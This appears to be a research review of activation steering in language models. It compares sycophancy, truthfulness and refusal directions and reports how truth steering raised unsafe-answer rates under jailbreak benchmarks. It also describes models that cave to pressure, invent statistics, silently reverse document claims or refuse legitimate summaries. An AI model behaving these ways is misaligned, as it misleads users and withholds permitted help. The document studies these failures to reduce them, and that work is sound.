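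Existing benchmarks could supply some of the questions. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) tested its alignment method on HoneSet, a set of 930 queries designed to make honesty and helpfulness conflict. A controlled comparison would still require writing and rating the four answers to each query.

The four averages would also show whether truthfulness has the same direction in helpful and unhelpful answers. A − C is the truth direction among helpful answers, and B − D is the truth direction among unhelpful ones. If the two differ greatly, a single angle between truthfulness and helpfulness would be misleading even with balanced data, and steering towards truth would require knowing whether the model was about to give a helpful or unhelpful answer.

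## Does agreeing with the user share a direction with being right?

Agreement with the user is easier to separate from correctness than helpfulness ratings are, because users are sometimes wrong. In small open-weight models, sycophancy and truthfulness appear to have different directions that point slightly away from each other. Researchers can tell from a model's activations whether it is agreeing with a true claim or a false one, but they have found it harder to reduce its agreement with false claims without also reducing its agreement with true ones.

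### The 2023 claim of a common direction

Rimsky (2023) made an early argument for a shared direction in *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*. She used an Anthropic dataset in which users describe themselves, state a view and ask an opinion question, such as whether private firms have too much influence on language research. For 5,000 of these questions, she ran Llama 2 7B on the answer that matched the user's view and on the one that didn't, and averaged the difference in activations at layer 29 of 32. She then used this average as a steering vector on TruthfulQA.

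Adding the vector made the answers less truthful, and subtracting it made them more truthful. For example, when asked what would happen if a penny dropped from the top of the Empire State Building hit you, the model answered "you would be killed" with the vector added and "you would be fine" with it subtracted. Rimsky concluded that sycophancy about opinions and false answers about facts share a direction. She suggested that a model may store one set of facts, along with how particular people's beliefs differ from them.

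The experiment left other explanations open. TruthfulQA's questions don't state a user's view, so the model had nobody to agree with. The vector also had a weaker effect on questions that Rimsky had designed to elicit sycophancy than on TruthfulQA, which is odd for a sycophancy vector. One commenter pointed out that many TruthfulQA questions have two obvious answers, the popular one and the literal one, so a random vector, which Rimsky had not tested, might also push the model from one to the other. Her sample answers suggest that the vector may partly control confidence, which could affect the scores because TruthfulQA rewards caution. Several answers begin "The answer is, of course" with the vector added, while with it subtracted the model calls the origin of fortune cookies "a bit of a mystery".

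### Truthfulness and giving in under pressure

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions head by head. They had Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B answer TruthfulQA questions, then challenged the answers with replies such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They counted a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one as sycophancy. They trained probes to detect these changes and steered against them in the heads where the probes were most accurate, using the same formula as Inference-Time Intervention.

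| Model | Steering in the heads | First answer correct (%) | Second answer correct (%) | Correct answers reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Random directions | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Against sycophancy | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random directions | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
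| Llama 3.2 3B | Against sycophancy | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |

Again, detecting reversals accurately did not guarantee control over them. A probe on Gemma's full activation at layer 15 detected reversals with 99.6% accuracy, but steering the full activation left the reversal rate at about 41%.

Genadi and colleagues then steered Gemma along the truthful direction from Inference-Time Intervention. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but the reversal rate hardly changed. Steering against sycophancy lowered the reversal rate and, by their account, had little effect on accuracy. They conclude that different mechanisms govern truthfulness and resistance to pressure.

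The results for Gemma separate agreeing with the user from being right less clearly. Nearly all the published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that was the test set, steering against sycophancy cut Gemma's reversals from 35 out of 86 correct first answers to 31 out of 90, a difference smaller than its standard error. Gemma's second answers also became 11 points more accurate, but slightly more than half of this gain came from correcting wrong first answers rather than keeping right ones. The evidence for Llama is stronger, since its reversals fell from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84 and the whole gain in the accuracy of its second answers came from keeping right ones. But Genadi and colleagues report the comparison with truthful steering only for Gemma.

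The sycophancy and truth directions had an average cosine of −0.22, with a spread of 0.12. The two properties shared 32% of their top 32 heads, compared with about 12% for random sets of 32 from Gemma's 272 heads. Steering against sycophancy uses the opposite direction, which has a cosine of +0.22 with truth, close to the 0.11 to 0.19 between truth and rated helpfulness. Under the simplest first-order model, reducing sycophancy would therefore make answers slightly truer.

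Genadi and colleagues describe the directions for agreement and truth as "partially overlapping yet largely separable". However, in their data the model is wrong exactly when it gives in to the user, so some overlap would appear even if the model stored agreement and truth separately.

Steering also left the model's manner unchanged in some examples. When a user challenged its answer on whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans or to the Stegosaurus, the steered Gemma still apologised and said the user was "absolutely correct" to question it, but then repeated its original, correct answer.

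### Agreement with true and false claims

A dataset must include both users who are right and users who are wrong to separate agreement from error. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues built one for *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), using arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They called agreement with a false claim sycophantic and agreement with a true claim genuine. They also added flattery to some replies to find a direction for praise.

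In the first ten layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. It fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

This pattern does not require a separate feature for sycophancy. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is a if the model agrees and −a if it disagrees, and the second is t if its reply is true and −t if it is false. If all four combinations are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from sycophantic agreement gives a direction proportional to (a, −t). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (a, t). Their cosine is

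(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

which is the formula that described truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. A cosine of 0.99 implies that t is about 7% of a, and a cosine of 0.07 that it is about 93%. The model may simply represent agreement first and the truth of its reply later. In that case, the sycophancy direction at layer 25 would have a cosine of about −0.7 with truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not measure this angle, and they describe the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty as an open question.

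They also combined each behaviour's directions from all nine datasets into a subspace, removed it from the activations and tested which behaviours they could still detect. In later layers, a behaviour became undetectable only when they removed its own subspace, which lowered the AUROC for sycophantic agreement to between 0.44 and 0.55. In the first ten layers, removing the genuine agreement subspace also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, which suggests that both depend on a general agreement signal there.

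The two-number model also predicts the later-layer result. With a = t = 1, removing the genuine-agreement direction, (1, 1), leaves sycophantic agreement at (1, −1) and correct disagreement at (−1, 1). It moves the other two combinations to (0, 0). Sycophantic agreement can still be distinguished from the other three combinations, although the model has no feature dedicated to it.

Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering results could come from separate vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement or from a single vector for agreement in general. In Qwen3-30B, steering for sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by 1.0. This appears highly selective, but the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Adding a general agreement vector would therefore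 raise only sycophantic agreement, since genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and subtracting it would lower only genuine agreement, since sycophantic agreement was already near zero. Vennemeyer and colleagues added the vector for sycophantic agreement and subtracted the one for genuine agreement, so a general vector could have produced the same selectivity.

A test on TruthfulQA questions avoids part of this problem. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with a user's false claim and 6.2% agreed with a true one. The sycophantic-agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement at least 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. This is weak evidence of selectivity, because multiplying both rates by the same factor would change sycophantic agreement eight times as much as genuine agreement. The genuine-agreement vector changed genuine agreement at least 2.9 times as much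 as any other behaviour, which is more persuasive because genuine agreement started at a lower rate. In longer conversations where users persisted with a false assumption, the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector.

The evidence is clearer for praise, whose direction was nearly orthogonal to the directions for both kinds of agreement. Steering along the praise direction had no measurable effect on agreement in the TruthfulQA test, so a model can become less flattering and still accept false claims.

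### Less agreement with true statements

Researchers often build a sycophancy vector by contrasting agreement with disagreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether such a vector also reduces agreement with facts. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct two contradictory opinions on each of 25 topics, in separate conversations with a "friend". On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, the model usually agreed with whichever opinion it was given. On settled scientific questions, it accepted the true statements and rejected the false ones.

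Buchan steered the model with the average layer 8 activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93% and fell by 89%. Agreement with true scientific statements started at 96% and fell by 14%, or by 20% in another comparison. Random directions produced a gap of only 7 points between the two kinds of topic.

The vector therefore reduced agreement in general, but some kinds much more than others. The starting rates are too similar to explain the difference. In log-odds, the scale on which a model's scores add up, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by about 4.8 and agreement with true statements by about 1.6.

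Buchan looked for the cause in the activations just before each reply. For each kind of agreement, Buchan took the subspace spanned by the main directions in which the activations varied. The two subspaces had a Grassmann similarity of 0.15 to 0.20, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical, compared with an average of 0.317 for random splits of the same activations. The smallest principal angle was 24°, and most of the others were between 65° and 89°.

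The model's activations distinguished the two kinds of agreement, but the steering vector's projections onto the two subspaces were almost equal, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. If the separation explained the behaviour, the vector should lie mostly in the sycophantic subspace. This result makes more sense if the effect of steering depends on the gradient of the agreement score, because the directions in which activations vary most need not be the ones that change the answer.

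Subject matter, rather than sycophancy, could also explain why the two subspaces differ. The sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, while the factual ones concerned science. Random splits mix the subjects, so they cannot rule this out.

Buchan offers two explanations for the uneven effect of steering. The difference may develop as the model writes its answer, or it may lie in a few attention heads and become hard to detect once a layer has added their outputs together. Steering individual heads and testing them on both sides of each topic could help decide between these explanations.

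The vector reduced agreement with true statements more when the model was already less sycophantic. When Buchan replaced the friendly conversation with a neutral question, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time before any steering. At half the main strength, the vector then cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a fall of 3% in the friendly version of this test. Applying it to every conversation would therefore reduce accuracy even in those with almost no sycophancy to remove. These results come from one model. On Mistral-7B, the vector lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which was too little for a useful comparison.

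### Differences between models

Rimsky's argument assumed that sycophancy about opinions and sycophancy about facts are related. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* that whether the two are related depends on the model. They wrote conversations in which the assistant first corrects a false claim or stays neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushes back. For each kind of conversation, they compared the model's activations when it gave in with its activations when it held its position.

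| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between factual and opinion steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on opinion conversations | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on factual conversations | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, steering with either vector changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally. In Llama, the factual vector could vary factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the opinion vector. The opinion vector could vary opinion sycophancy by 59 points, compared with 19 for the factual vector.

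This difference makes it useful to steer the two kinds of sycophancy separately. With a single vector built from both kinds of conversation, Baez and colleagues could lower Llama's rates only to 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy without degrading its answers. Applying the two vectors with separately chosen strengths lowered these rates to 9% and 7%.

The difference between Gemma and Llama may come partly from the choice of layer. Baez and colleagues chose the layer where steering worked best, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the angle between the directions for two kinds of agreement can change from almost 0° to almost 90° across the layers of one model. Comparing the cosine at every layer would show whether the two models differ or only reach the same angle at different layers.

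Other evidence suggests that several forms of sycophancy share a component. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma 2 9B three personas, one that agrees out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. They placed each persona in the same 948 situations and subtracted the activations for a neutral persona. A classifier that saw only the text identified the persona 57.8% of the time, while probes on the activations did so perfectly from layer 14 onward. The three personas nevertheless shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in directions with less variance.

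Adding the eight main directions for a persona to a neutral run recovered 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing a persona's main directions had less than 7% of the maximum effect, but Jain and colleagues defined the maximum as the effect of setting the entire layer to zero, which is a drastic intervention. They also removed the directions only at the last token of one layer, so the model could still recover the information from earlier tokens. The behaviour can therefore survive this removal even if the common direction is important.

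The common direction may partly reflect the instructions, because the prompts made all three personas accommodating but not the neutral one. Jain and colleagues could still tell the three forms apart with 96.7% accuracy when the pressure came only from the situation, but that test did not examine what the forms share.

### How separable are sycophancy and truthfulness?

The description "partially overlapping yet largely separable" fits the geometry reasonably well, but there is little direct evidence on this. Only Genadi and colleagues measured the angle between the sycophancy and truth directions. The other cosines are between different kinds of agreement and range from −0.11 to 0.99 depending on the model and layer.

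Genadi and colleagues may also have underestimated the overlap. In the two-number model, their sycophancy direction would be (a, −t), because every reply that gives in is also false. A cosine of −0.22 with truth then implies that t is only 23% of a, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues' cosine at layer 25 of Qwen3-30B implies 93%. The two studies used different models, methods and examples. Genadi and colleagues' truthful direction came from single questions and answers, and truth directions can change with the form of the prompt. A truth direction taken from the challenged answers might lie closer to the opposite of sycophancy.

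Probes distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones almost perfectly in the middle layers. Steering has not yet separated them as precisely, because one of the behaviours was already at its limit in the clearest experiments, and Buchan's vector weakened both. A fixed vector shifts every reply in the same way, whether or not the user is right. Reducing sycophancy without losing correct agreement may require steering that depends on what the model represents about the user's claim.

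### Training models to be warmer

Even if two properties have separate directions, ordinary training can change both. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to the closed model GPT-4o, on 1,617 real conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the assistant's replies to sound warmer. Their instructions to GPT-4o, printed in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to preserve every fact but also to validate the user's feelings.

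The warmer models made more errors on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. Their error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11 points when users stated a false belief, and by 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. Sycophancy cannot explain all of the increase, because much of it occurred when users had stated no belief to agree with.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. Three of the models did about as well as the originals, or better, after training on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. General knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed in the warm models, except for an 8.6-point fall in general knowledge for Llama 3.1 8B. After adjusting for reply length, warmth training still increased errors by 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for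 it had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes such declines. They trained models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm versions of them. They also built a dataset of 4,803 warm replies to questions resembling those in the tests. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and the honesty score on MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally.

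| Model | TruthfulQA: untrained | Original replies | Warm replies | Warm replies, matched tasks | MASK: untrained | Warm replies, matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

"Untrained" here means before this extra training. Training on the original replies lowered TruthfulQA accuracy at least as much as training on the warm ones, so in this experiment the drop came from the conversations themselves. With matched tasks, warmth caused almost no drop in TruthfulQA accuracy.

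The two studies' controls differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and kept ChatGPT's original replies, which may have been worse than those the models they were training could already write. Ibrahim and colleagues had a model rewrite the replies for both the warm and the cold versions, so their control comes closer to isolating tone, although "cold" replies may differ from warm ones in more than warmth.

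Honesty fell more than truthfulness. Warm training on matched tasks lowered the MASK score in all three models. With 125 questions, the drop was almost four standard errors in Llama but only 1.6 in Qwen. Training on the same prompts with a tone suited to each task gave better scores (0.42, 0.51 and 0.62) than uniform warmth. That version included firm replies to users who were wrong, so the improvement may come from training on disagreement. The warm-trained models kept most of their ability to recognise misconceptions but contradicted their own answers more often under pressure. Truth probes trained on plain statements also miss this behaviour when it takes the form of sycophantic lying.

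## Why can steering towards truth weaken refusal?

Willingness to answer, the third meaning of helpfulness, links truthfulness to safety because a model that withholds less also gives more information to people who ask for something harmful. In one experiment, strong steering towards truth nearly doubled a small model's score on TruthfulQA but raised its rate of unsafe answers from under 1% to about 75%. Later studies suggest that much of the loss of safety from steering comes from a part of the vector that can be removed, although they have not shown this for a truthfulness vector.

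### Withholding information

Whether a refusal counts for or against truthfulness depends on the definition. TruthfulQA scores an abstention as fully truthful, but *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) defines a truthful model as one that gives correct answers from the knowledge it has and suppresses as little harmless information as possible. By this definition, a needless refusal makes a model less truthful "by omission", so making the model more truthful should also make it refuse less.

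Harmless and harmful requests can look alike. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above 0, and each unit of steering lowers that score by 1. A nurse's question about the signs of an overdose might score 0.5, while openly harmful requests score between 2 and 4. With one unit of steering, the model answers the nurse and still refuses all the openly harmful requests. With three units, it also answers about half of the harmful ones.

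A model that is more willing to answer is not necessarily more truthful. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a loaded question about race and crime. The original model declined to discuss it, while the steered model gave a crime rate for each of six groups. Mahmoud and colleagues present these rates as factual context, but all six end in 44.6 or 44.9. Real statistics would almost never show that pattern, so the model probably invented them.

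### The cost at each strength

Mahmoud and colleagues first tested Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX, two existing methods for making Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful. TruthX learns a truthful direction with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs activations. Both methods improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA but also made it answer more of the harmful requests in two standard sets, AdvBench (about 500 prompts) and StrongReject (about 300). The researchers used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to identify unsafe answers.

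The paper reports the same trend in larger models. With Inference-Time Intervention, Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 26%, 9% and 21% of the AdvBench prompts. But the paper gives no rates for these models without steering, so the size of any increase is unknown.

They then tested whether a single direction could produce both effects. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers, using a rank-one update. If x is the input to the modified layer, such an update adds

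b (a · x)

to the layer's output. The vector b is the direction, and the number a · x sets how far each token moves along it. Steering along b made the model hallucinate more, and steering the opposite way made it more truthful.

| Strength towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Unsafe on AdvBench (%) | Unsafe on StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (towards hallucination) | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
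| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

The share of unsafe answers on AdvBench rises steeply only past a steering strength of 2. Up to that point, it rises by 1.4 percentage points, or about seven prompts. Over the next two steps, it rises by 66.5 points. The low starting rate does not fully explain this jump, because the increase in log-odds is also much larger from 2 to 3 (2.8) than in the two steps before it (0.4 and 0.6).

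At a strength of 2, accuracy is only 1.2 points higher than without steering, which would be within sampling error even with 800 test questions, so this seemingly safe setting brings almost no benefit. In this experiment, the model became clearly more truthful only at strengths where it also refused much less often.

The experiment does not show that steering towards truth specifically causes the fall in refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report testing a random direction of the same size, and they steered towards hallucination only at a strength of 1. If steering towards hallucination at a strength of 5 also broke the model's refusals, the cause would be strong steering in general. Some of the steered answers open with phrases such as "I'm'd be happy to help you with that", a sign that the steering was disrupting the model's language. General damage of this kind could explain part of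 the fall in refusals, though it would not easily explain the rise in accuracy.

The unsafe rates may also include some harmless answers. One printed example of a successful attack, from the model steered with Inference-Time Intervention, is an ordinary guide to lighting a campfire. Another example is harmful. A model steered with TruthX gave advice on writing an article that makes a false claim about a vaccine, so steering towards truth had not made it unwilling to help spread a falsehood.

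### Heads that affect both truth and refusal

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that carry information about both hallucination and refusal. To find the heads behind false answers, they switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a wrong answer and a right answer fell. A head's influence is

C = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer).

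If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, C is 0.4 and the head supports hallucination. Each head's refusal score is calculated in the same way, by comparing a refusal with a harmful answer.

Some attention heads ranked highly for both hallucination and refusal. Steering towards truth reduced the influence of the refusal heads as well as the hallucination heads. When the researchers interfered with the 20 heads that mattered most for both, the model gave many more unsafe answers even without steering.

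This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it appears. The refusal heads were found using 157 prompts for which steering towards truth had already produced unsafe answers, so it is unsurprising that steering weakened the heads that support refusal on those prompts. A fair test would also include prompts that the steered model still refused.

The test format may also have created some of the overlap. Both tests gave the model two options and required it to answer A or B. Heads that process the options or select a letter would affect both scores, even if they played no part in truthfulness or refusal in ordinary conversation.

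Interfering with the shared heads also doesn't show that they link the two properties. The researchers had chosen these heads partly because they support refusal, so an increase in unsafe answers was to be expected. They did not report the effect on truthfulness, or the effect of interfering with the same number of random heads. That comparison matters because masking random heads also did damage in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

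Even heads that carry both properties may store them along separate directions, as Ma and colleagues' results for truthfulness and helpfulness suggest. Mahmoud and colleagues' remedy relies on this possibility.

### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

The remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A head may mix several kinds of information, but a feature often corresponds to just one. Mahmoud and colleagues trained theirs on a billion tokens of web text and chat. They found the features that mattered most for refusing about 200 harmful prompts and for giving wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. They discarded features that appeared in both groups.

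The remaining refusal features span a subspace. During fine-tuning, the researchers removed the part of each gradient update g that lay in this subspace:

g⊥ = g − Πg

where Πg is the projection of g onto the refusal subspace. For example, if the subspace is the direction (1, 0) and the update is (0.6, 0.8), the model receives only (0, 0.8). It can still learn, but not by changing the protected features.

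They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless commonsense questions and tested it on seven language tasks. The accuracy column below averages the seven published scores.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Unsafe on AdvBench (%) | Unsafe on StrongReject (%) | Multiple-choice TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 34.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.7 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 34.6 |
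| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | 76.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 33.2 |
| LoRA with refusal protected | 75.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 36.5 |

Mahmoud and colleagues print three averages that are too low, and all three errors make the new method look better by comparison. They list an average of 56.15% for plain fine-tuning and claim a gain of about 19 points over it, but the seven scores in that row average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6 points. Plain fine-tuning of a Qwen model averages 70.0%, not 61.26%, which reduces the new method's advantage there from 13 points to 4. SaLoRA, a rival method, averages 54.8% on Llama, not 38.97%.

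LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, is the fairer comparison because the new method also uses it. Protecting refusal lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and reduced the number of AdvBench prompts that got unsafe answers from about 15 to 3.

Protecting the refusal features helped much more when a tenth of the training data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers. The model then gave unsafe answers to 55% of AdvBench prompts after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with 4% when the researchers protected those features. Protecting 100 random features per layer reduced the rate only to 40%, so most of the benefit depends on choosing the right features.

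These results do not show that truthfulness and refusal have to change together. Plain fine-tuning weakened refusal, raising the unsafe rate on AdvBench more than tenfold, but it barely changed the TruthfulQA score. With refusal protected, the score rose by 1.7 points, about one standard error for the benchmark's 817 questions.

In addition, the large trade-off came from steering, but Mahmoud and colleagues applied the remedy to fine-tuning. They did not test whether removing refusal features from their truth direction would make steering safer.

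### Does the cost come from truth or from the vector?

Greater truthfulness may not unavoidably weaken refusal, in which case a correction to the vector could prevent the effect. If the vector merely happens to contain a component that suppresses refusal, removing that component should help. Two later studies tested this idea on other behaviours.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits including self-awareness, sycophancy, openness and hallucination. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals). Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of successful attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

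The direction of a trait's steering vector predicted its effect better than the trait's meaning did. The researchers measured the cosine between each steering vector and the difference-in-means direction for refusal. In five of the six models, this cosine accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in how steering changed attack success under one type of jailbreak. In the smallest model, it accounted for 2%. The correlation and p-value reported for the smallest model imply that the regression used only about nine vectors, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

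Even a small overlap with the refusal direction can weaken refusal. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fitted line implies that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction raises attack success by about 18 points more per unit of steering than an orthogonal vector does. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference is under 4 points.

The same overlap affected harmless requests, as one would expect if usefulness and safety both depend on willingness to answer. In the Qwen models, steering along the self-awareness direction, which points away from refusal, reduced needless refusals, while steering along the direction for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, sharply increased them.

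The sycophancy result suggests that models can give better answers without refusing less. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised attack success, and the sycophancy vector pointed away from refusal, so steering against sycophancy should strengthen refusal. Genadi and colleagues found that steering against sycophancy made models keep more of their correct answers under pressure. If both effects hold in the same model, this steering would improve accuracy and strengthen refusal, whereas the steering in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment weakened refusal.

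Li, Fastowski and colleagues then subtracted each steering vector's component along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the component they removed. The second explanation fits Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that orthogonal directions need not be representationally independent, meaning that changing one can still affect the other in later layers.

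Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, therefore learned which component to remove instead of assuming it was the refusal direction. They again subtracted the steering vector's component along a single direction, but they chose that direction to preserve refusals of harmful requests under steering. The corrected vector also had to have nearly the same effect on the intended trait as the original, and it could not increase refusals of harmless requests. Whenever a candidate broke one of these two limits, training gave that limit more weight.

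The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three traits and seven attack conditions.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors had 105%, 88% and 113% of the original vectors' effect on the intended traits, in the same order of models. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests were at most about 4 points higher than with the original vectors. In a test on the smaller Qwen model, removing one direction preserved the intended effect better than removing two, four or eight.

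Both limits were necessary. For one trait in Llama, the full method left attack success 1.6 points above the unsteered level and did not increase false refusals. Without either limit, attack success fell slightly below the unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 50 points. If a study reports only a drop in unsafe answers, the model may be refusing almost everything.

Still, "separable" may overstate how cleanly the component that weakens refusal can be removed from the rest of the vector. Removing only that component should return attack success to its unsteered level, but in Qwen2.5-7B it fell nearly 9 points lower. The optimisation rewards extra refusals on harmful prompts, so the corrected vector probably strengthens refusal.

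Under one jailbreak that gives Qwen2.5-7B a persona, Li and Kasneci lowered attack success by 11 points when they added the corrected vector and by 29 points when they subtracted it. If the effect were proportional to steering strength, subtracting the vector would have raised attack success. Some of the improvement may therefore come from disrupting the jailbreak.

Steering with the original vectors often weakened refusal in both directions in Llama-3.1-8B, too. Mahmoud and colleagues used a closely related Llama model, so this result makes the missing test of strong steering towards hallucination more important.

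Li and Kasneci mainly tested corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, with additional tests of sycophancy, short-sightedness and conciseness. For the main traits, most of the loss of safety came from a part of the vector that can be removed. A truth vector could behave differently, especially if some of its benefit comes from making the model withhold less. To test this, researchers could apply the same correction to Mahmoud and colleagues' truth direction, then measure both TruthfulQA accuracy and needless refusals.

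### When alignment training overrides a document

Strengthening a model's safety behaviour can also make it less accurate. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to summarise a document containing a claim they would normally reject. A faithful summary reports that claim whether or not it is true. The model may add a separate disclaimer but may not quietly change the claim.

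Reporting a document accurately differs from being truthful about the world. One document claimed that nuclear radiation causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o was instructed to report only what the document said, but it wrote that the document presented evidence refuting this claim. Radiation does not kill immediately at every dose, but the summary reversed what the document claimed.

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model should accept and the other made a conflicting claim. They measured how much less often a model's summaries were faithful to the conflicting version. This gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points across the 22 models and training checkpoints they tested. It was near zero for subjective topics on which the models had no confident view.

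Models with similar gaps could fail in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest gap, refused to summarise 47% of the conflicting documents on unsafe or socially sensitive topics and silently reversed the claim in only 1%. A 70-billion-parameter model from the open Tulu 3 family silently reversed the claim in 47%. A refusal is unhelpful but visible, whereas a reversed summary may look helpful to a reader who hasn't seen the original.

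In the Tulu model, the overall gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To test whether safety training was responsible, Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without safety data. Removing the data reduced the gap on safety-related documents from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but increased it on factual and mathematical documents from 20.8 to 25.0. Safety data therefore explain about a fifth of the gap on safety-related documents in this experiment. The rest may come partly from other preference data and partly from the model relying on its own knowledge.

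Changing the preference data to reward faithful summaries of conflicting documents had a larger effect, reducing the overall gap in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The researchers did not measure whether this made the model less safe or less capable.

Steering also raised the share of faithful summaries from Gemma-3-27B-IT from 76% to 93% on 100 cases. The steering direction came from differences between the model's activations on the conflicting and acceptable versions in 82 pairs of documents. In a smaller test of different strengths, the benefit peaked and then collapsed at about twice the best strength.

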